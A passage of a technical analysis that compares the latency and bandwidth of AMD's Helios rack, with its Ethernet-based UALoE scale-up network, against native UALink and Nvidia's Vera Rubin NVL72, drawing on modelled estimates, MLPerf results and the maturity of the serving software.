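The standard estimate for a collective is:

time = steps × fixed delay + bytes each GPU sends ÷ bandwidth

A step is a round of transfers that must finish before the next round can start. The fixed delay is any delay that does not depend on transfer size, including that from the link hardware, the switch and any retimers.

If each of 72 GPUs in a training job holds a 1 GB array of corrections to the model's weights, each GPU sends 1.97 GB during an all-reduce, which takes about 1.1 milliseconds at 1.8 TB per second. An extra microsecond of delay lengthens the transfer by 0.1 per cent, while losing 10 per cent of the bandwidth adds 0.12 milliseconds, more than 100 times as much.

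Delay matters more for small arrays. The table assumes a two-step all-reduce with a fixed delay of one microsecond per step. It then either adds 125 nanoseconds per step, the top of APNIC's range for an Ethernet switch, or cuts bandwidth by 10 per cent. All the figures are illustrative, not measured.

| Array on each GPU | Time before any loss | Slowdown from 125 ns more per step | Slowdown from 10% less bandwidth |
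|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB | 2.1 µs | 12% | 0.6% |
| 10 MB | 13 µs | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| 1 GB | 1,098 µs | 0.02% | 11% |

The 10 per cent loss is larger than the likely difference between UALoE and native UALink. If UALoE's headers resemble those of Broadcom's SUE, they use about three percentage points more of the link's bandwidth than native UALink's headers do, which would add about 35 microseconds to the 1 GB all-reduce.

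Generating text involves many more small exchanges. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 58 layers with experts, and each needs two all-to-all exchanges, one to the experts and one back. Each token then takes 116 exchanges in sequence, so an extra 0.5 microseconds per exchange adds 58 microseconds per token.

How much this matters depends on how long the whole step takes. If each step produces one token for each user, a 20-millisecond step gives every user 50 tokens per second and a 5-millisecond step gives 200.

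| Extra delay per exchange | Added per token | Share of a 20 ms step | Share of a 5 ms step | Share of a 1 ms step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 µs | 14.5 µs | 0.07% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.23 µs | 26 µs | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 µs | 58 µs | 0.3% | 1.2% | 5.8% |

The middle row combines the slower Ethernet switch with two retimers that each wait for four blocks of error-correcting code, so half a microsecond is a pessimistic estimate of the extra delay in Helios.

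Only very fast text generation would lose much performance, and AMD does not plan to rely on Helios alone for that. AMD's *News Highlights* from the July launch describes a joint system that combines Helios with low-latency hardware from Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia is also adding a specialised chip, the Groq 3 LPX, to its inference racks.

Bandwidth becomes more important when a rack serves many users at once. If each GPU handles 128 tokens per step and sends each token to eight experts, at 14,336 bytes per copy, it sends 14.7 MB in every exchange. That takes 8.2 microseconds at 1.8 TB per second. The 116 exchanges take 0.95 milliseconds in total, nearly a fifth of a 5-millisecond step.

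In this example, SUE-sized headers would add about 30 microseconds per step compared with native UALink, and the slower Ethernet switch would add another 14.5. Together, these delays make up 0.9 per cent of a 5-millisecond step. But if native UALink ran at only 128 gigabits per lane, as SemiAnalysis reports for the MI455X, its exchanges would take a total of 1.48 milliseconds per step, about half a millisecond longer than with UALoE.

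The same calculation for Nvidia's rack, at its current 1.5 TB per second each way, gives 1.14 milliseconds. Sending the data for each exchange takes 1.6 microseconds longer than on Helios, so NVLink would be faster overall only if its fixed delay were shorter by more than that. With only one token per GPU, the difference in sending time is 13 nanoseconds, so a slightly shorter fixed delay would be enough to make NVLink faster.

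### What the estimate leaves out

The formula assumes that traffic is spread evenly across GPUs, but some experts receive more tokens than others. If one GPU in the 128-token example had to receive twice the average amount, the exchange would take 16.3 microseconds instead of 8.2. That increase is far larger than the extra delay of an Ethernet switch.

Software also adds delay. A program has to start each transfer, and the receiving GPU has to detect that the data has arrived before using it. If these steps take several microseconds on one rack and one microsecond on the other, the difference will be larger than any delay the switches add.

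Overlapping communication with computation can hide the communication time completely. In two-batch overlap, the software splits users' requests into two groups, and the GPUs compute for one group while they exchange data for the other. If the computation takes 30 microseconds and the exchange takes 10, slowing the exchange to 10.5 microseconds does not increase the total time.

Burke notes that the MI455X's DMA engine makes this kind of overlap easier. AMD also lists overlapping computation and communication as a feature of its ROCm software. But AMD was late to support the technique. SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, planned two-batch overlap for the first half of 2025. According to Shan and colleagues, support through AMD's communication library arrived only in February 2026, and within days a maintainer asked for it to be removed because it had broken the automated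 tests.

Some large transfers can also tolerate delay without any overlap. In disaggregated inference, which many operators now use, one group of GPUs processes prompts and another generates the answers. The first group must send its KV cache to the second, and Shan and colleagues estimate the cache at 290 MB for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1. At Helios's peak bandwidth, the transfer takes about 160 microseconds and happens once per prompt, so an extra half-microsecond would make no noticeable difference.

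### AMD's modelled comparisons

AMD used modelling for its first performance comparisons with Vera Rubin NVL72. At the July launch, AMD claimed that Helios produces more tokens per second per GPU at low, medium and high interactivity (the speed at which each user receives text). Burke describes the gains as double-digit percentages at all three levels. AMD also claimed up to 30 per cent more tokens per dollar.

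Both claims rest on a single workload, which runs Kimi K2 Thinking, a large mixture-of-experts model, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. According to AMD's footnotes, its throughput figures come from modelling in July 2026. AMD compared them with figures that Nvidia had published for its own rack, which were also modelled rather than measured. The footnotes do not give the network delay or efficiency that AMD assumed, so outsiders cannot check how AMD modelled Ethernet.

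Even a perfect model of the two racks would not show how much performance Helios loses by using Ethernet. On the specifications at the time, Helios had 50 per cent more memory, 6 per cent more memory bandwidth and 15 per cent more peak computing speed in four-bit arithmetic than Nvidia's rack. These advantages could hide a slowdown from the network. If the memory and processors made Helios 20 per cent faster and the network made it 5 per cent slower, it would still be 14 per cent faster overall. To isolate the effect of Ethernet, AMD would also have to model the same rack with native UALink.

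The tokens-per-dollar figure is an even less direct measure of the network because it depends on price. AMD used projected hourly prices for the GPUs. A rack with 10 per cent more throughput and a 15 per cent lower price would deliver 29 per cent more tokens per dollar, nearly all of the advantage AMD claims.

The actual price for AMD's largest customers may be very different from that projection. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD has promised Meta and OpenAI shares that could be worth about 105 per cent of what they spend. The full amount depends on how much they buy and on AMD's share price reaching $600.

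Burke doubted that customers would see exactly the advantages AMD had modelled. Nvidia's October specification cut may also have changed the comparison, but it affected both memory bandwidth and NVLink bandwidth, so it does not help separate their effects.

### MLPerf and AMD's November result

MLPerf is a set of AI benchmarks that companies run under common rules, and the industry consortium MLCommons publishes the results. MLPerf's Offline test gives a system all the requests at once and measures throughput. The Server test sends requests over time and limits how long each may take, so it is more sensitive to delay.

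In the MLPerf v6.0 round of April 2026, Nvidia connected four GB300 racks, the generation before Vera Rubin, for a total of 288 GPUs. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, the combined system produced about 2.49 million tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 in the Offline test, or about 8,650 per GPU.

Vera Rubin first appeared in the next round, v6.1 (Schilling, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026), whose results MLCommons released on 16 September. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a 72-GPU Vera Rubin system was 95 per cent faster than the GB300. AMD had the highest DeepSeek-R1 throughput in both the Offline and Server tests, but it used 512 of its older MI355X GPUs. Those GPUs do not use UALoE, so this result is not evidence about the Helios network.

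On 12 November, AMD published a measured result of 21,333 tokens per second per GPU for the MI455X on DeepSeek-R1. AMD reported that this was up to 30 per cent more than Nvidia's September entry for Vera Rubin, which implies about 16,400 for Nvidia. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, reports that AMD ran the test in its own laboratory in October, following the MLPerf Offline configuration, but did not submit the result to MLPerf. Peddie advises buyers to compare the numerical precision, hardware and software behind the two results before applying them to a production service.

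The result is good evidence that the MI455X can run a large model quickly. It is much weaker evidence about the rack's network, partly because neither Peddie nor ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026) gives the number of GPUs in the test. ServerNews says only that the GPUs were part of a Helios system.

The number of GPUs per copy matters because DeepSeek-R1 needs very little of the rack. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission* (Mathews, 2026) gives the model's size as 671 billion parameters. At four bits each, they take up about 336 GB, so a single MI455X could hold the whole model with 96 GB to spare. If every GPU ran its own copy, the scale-up network would carry almost no traffic. The spare 96 GB leaves limited room for the KV cache, which gave AMD a reason to use more GPUs per copy, but four might have been enough.

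A test on four GPUs in one compute tray would still send traffic through the Tomahawk switches, but each GPU would exchange data with only three others, compared with 71 in a rack-wide all-to-all. Such a test would show little about congestion or tail latency, and the Offline test does not penalise delay.

A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, so it cannot hold a four-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1 on its own. Part of AMD's lead might therefore come from needing less communication, not from communicating faster. The MI450X, which AMD announced on the same day, would allow a fairer comparison because it has 288 GB of memory, like Rubin, but keeps the MI455X's processors, memory bandwidth and network links. According to Peddie, AMD has not given a price or availability date for the MI450X.

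ServerNews links the November result to Helios's higher memory and scale-up bandwidth. After Nvidia's cut, Helios leads by about 20 per cent in both, so one overall score cannot show which helped. To find out, AMD would need to repeat the test with slower scale-up links and see whether the score changed.

Software could also account for much of the difference. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's software improvements raised performance by up to 1.6 times between v6.0 and v6.1, twice the gain that AMD claims over Vera Rubin. In June, AMD (2026) reported that its engineers had made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times faster on the MI355X in less than a month without changing the hardware. The starting point must have been very slow, but a benchmark from the first week would have been useless for judging the chip or its links.

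NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* similarly concludes from the April round that software, how operators divide the work, and network layout affect the results as much as the chips do.

### InferenceX and customer tests

SemiAnalysis runs a separate benchmark, InferenceX, which tracks the performance of open-source serving software over time. In July, Shan and colleagues discussed results for AMD's MI355X. They found that disaggregated inference on that chip was often slower than inference on a single server, or only slightly faster, although it increased throughput two- to threefold on DeepSeek-R1. Traffic between servers used the scale-out network, so these results do not measure UALoE either.

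In InferenceX's tests, the MI355X also gave less accurate answers when it ran DeepSeek-R1 with the model's experts on different GPUs and 64 requests at a time. It scored about 80 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about 94 per cent at every other number of requests tested. A speed test alone would miss this fault, so any test of rack-wide inference on Helios would also need to check the answers.

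Customers have tested Helios but have published little about its speed. In July, AMD said that Meta had begun testing workloads on Helios racks and that OpenAI expected to bring its first racks online in the fourth quarter. These statements, and the chief executive's remarks to analysts in November, suggest that the network works well enough to run real software, but they include no figures for throughput or delay.

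Independent tests should become easier as more racks reach customers. The server maker Supermicro began shipping Helios systems in early November, according to Peddie.

### Software for using the whole rack

The largest measured effect in this area comes from wide expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over many GPUs. In an example from Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each expert layer, so each GPU holds 32 experts per layer when the model runs on eight GPUs and four when it runs on 64. Holding fewer experts frees memory on each GPU for more users' KV caches. Each expert also receives more tokens at a time, so the GPU does more work each time it reads the expert's weights.

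Nvidia reports that spreading the experts of DeepSeek-V3.2 over 16 or 32 GPUs instead of four or eight raised throughput per GPU by up to 2.28 times on its GB200 rack. This is a best-case figure from a company that sells the rack, but even a quarter of that gain would be far larger than the loss of about 1 per cent that Ethernet might cause.

Helios could not yet benefit from this in July. Shan and colleagues examined the public software and found no support for wide expert parallelism on the MI455X at any level:

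- SGLang's version for the MI455X included a copy of MoRI, AMD's library for exchanging expert data, that was too old to support the chip. AMD had written newer code, but SGLang did not yet use it.
- The developers of vLLM, another widely used serving program, had removed MoRI from their MI455X version. They had run four models on a simulator and early chips, with unstable results.
- The published instructions for running DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V4 used tensor parallelism within a single compute tray or server.
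- AMD had not finished the code that multiplies the expert weights on the MI455X when different GPUs hold different experts.

The gap was in the software, not UALoE. Shan and colleagues expected wide expert parallelism to work once AMD connected the newer MoRI code to SGLang. AMD had validated the method on the MI355X with experts spread over 16 GPUs, although some models still needed special fixes.

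According to Shan and colleagues, five or six engineers were responsible for all of MoRI, whose plan for the second half of 2026 included support for the full Helios rack. AMD had missed its July target for automatic nightly tests of SGLang and vLLM on the MI455X and moved it to October.

It is unclear whether AMD has since closed the gap. The November result on DeepSeek-R1 shows that AMD's software had improved enough to run that model quickly, but AMD could have achieved it without spreading the model's experts across the rack. Nightly tests would help keep support for this technique working, but would not by themselves provide it.

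The gap may matter less to the largest buyers, who write much of their own software. Shan and colleagues report that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used the company's Claude model over a weekend to get Anthropic's internal inference software running on AMD hardware. Smaller customers are more likely to depend on SGLang and vLLM.

Missing software also makes the network harder to judge. A model that runs on four GPUs puts little traffic through the switches, so early Helios benchmarks could hide any slowdown that Ethernet causes. Once experts are spread over all 72 GPUs, every layer needs two rack-wide exchanges, and any weakness in UALoE will affect performance more.

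### A test that would isolate the link

The clearest comparison would be to time the same collective operations, all-reduce and all-to-all, on Helios and Vera Rubin NVL72 without running an AI model. The tests would cover transfers from about 1 KB to 1 GB, first with a few GPUs and then with all 72. Small transfers would show the fixed delay, and large ones would show the usable bandwidth.

Transfer times for two message sizes are enough for a rough estimate of fixed delay and bandwidth. If a one-step transfer took 2 microseconds for 1 KB and 60 microseconds for 100 MB, the fixed delay would be about 2 microseconds, and the remaining 58 microseconds would imply a bandwidth of 1.72 TB per second. Testing more sizes would show where this simple calculation stops working, for example because the software switches to a different method. The 3.2 TB per second that AMD presented at Hot Chips could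 be one of these measurements if AMD published the test conditions.

Testers would have to repeat each transfer many thousands of times and report times for the slowest 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent as well as the average, both on an idle network and with other traffic running. They would also need to run Nvidia's all-reduce twice, with and without the switches adding up the data.

The two companies' communication libraries would still affect the results. A simpler test can reduce their influence. One GPU writes a few bytes to another, which writes back as soon as it detects them. Half the round-trip time is roughly the delay of the link and switch plus the time the GPUs take to issue and detect the writes.

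None of this would show how UALoE's performance differs from that of native UALink. That would require testing MI455X GPUs connected through UALink switches. A Helios owner could still measure how much the network limits a particular model. Turning off six of the 12 switch chips would halve each GPU's bandwidth to 0.9 TB per second. If the model then lost only 2 per cent of its speed, a few percentage points of header overhead could hardly affect its speed. Adding a half-microsecond wait before every exchange would similarly test the model's sensitivity to delay.
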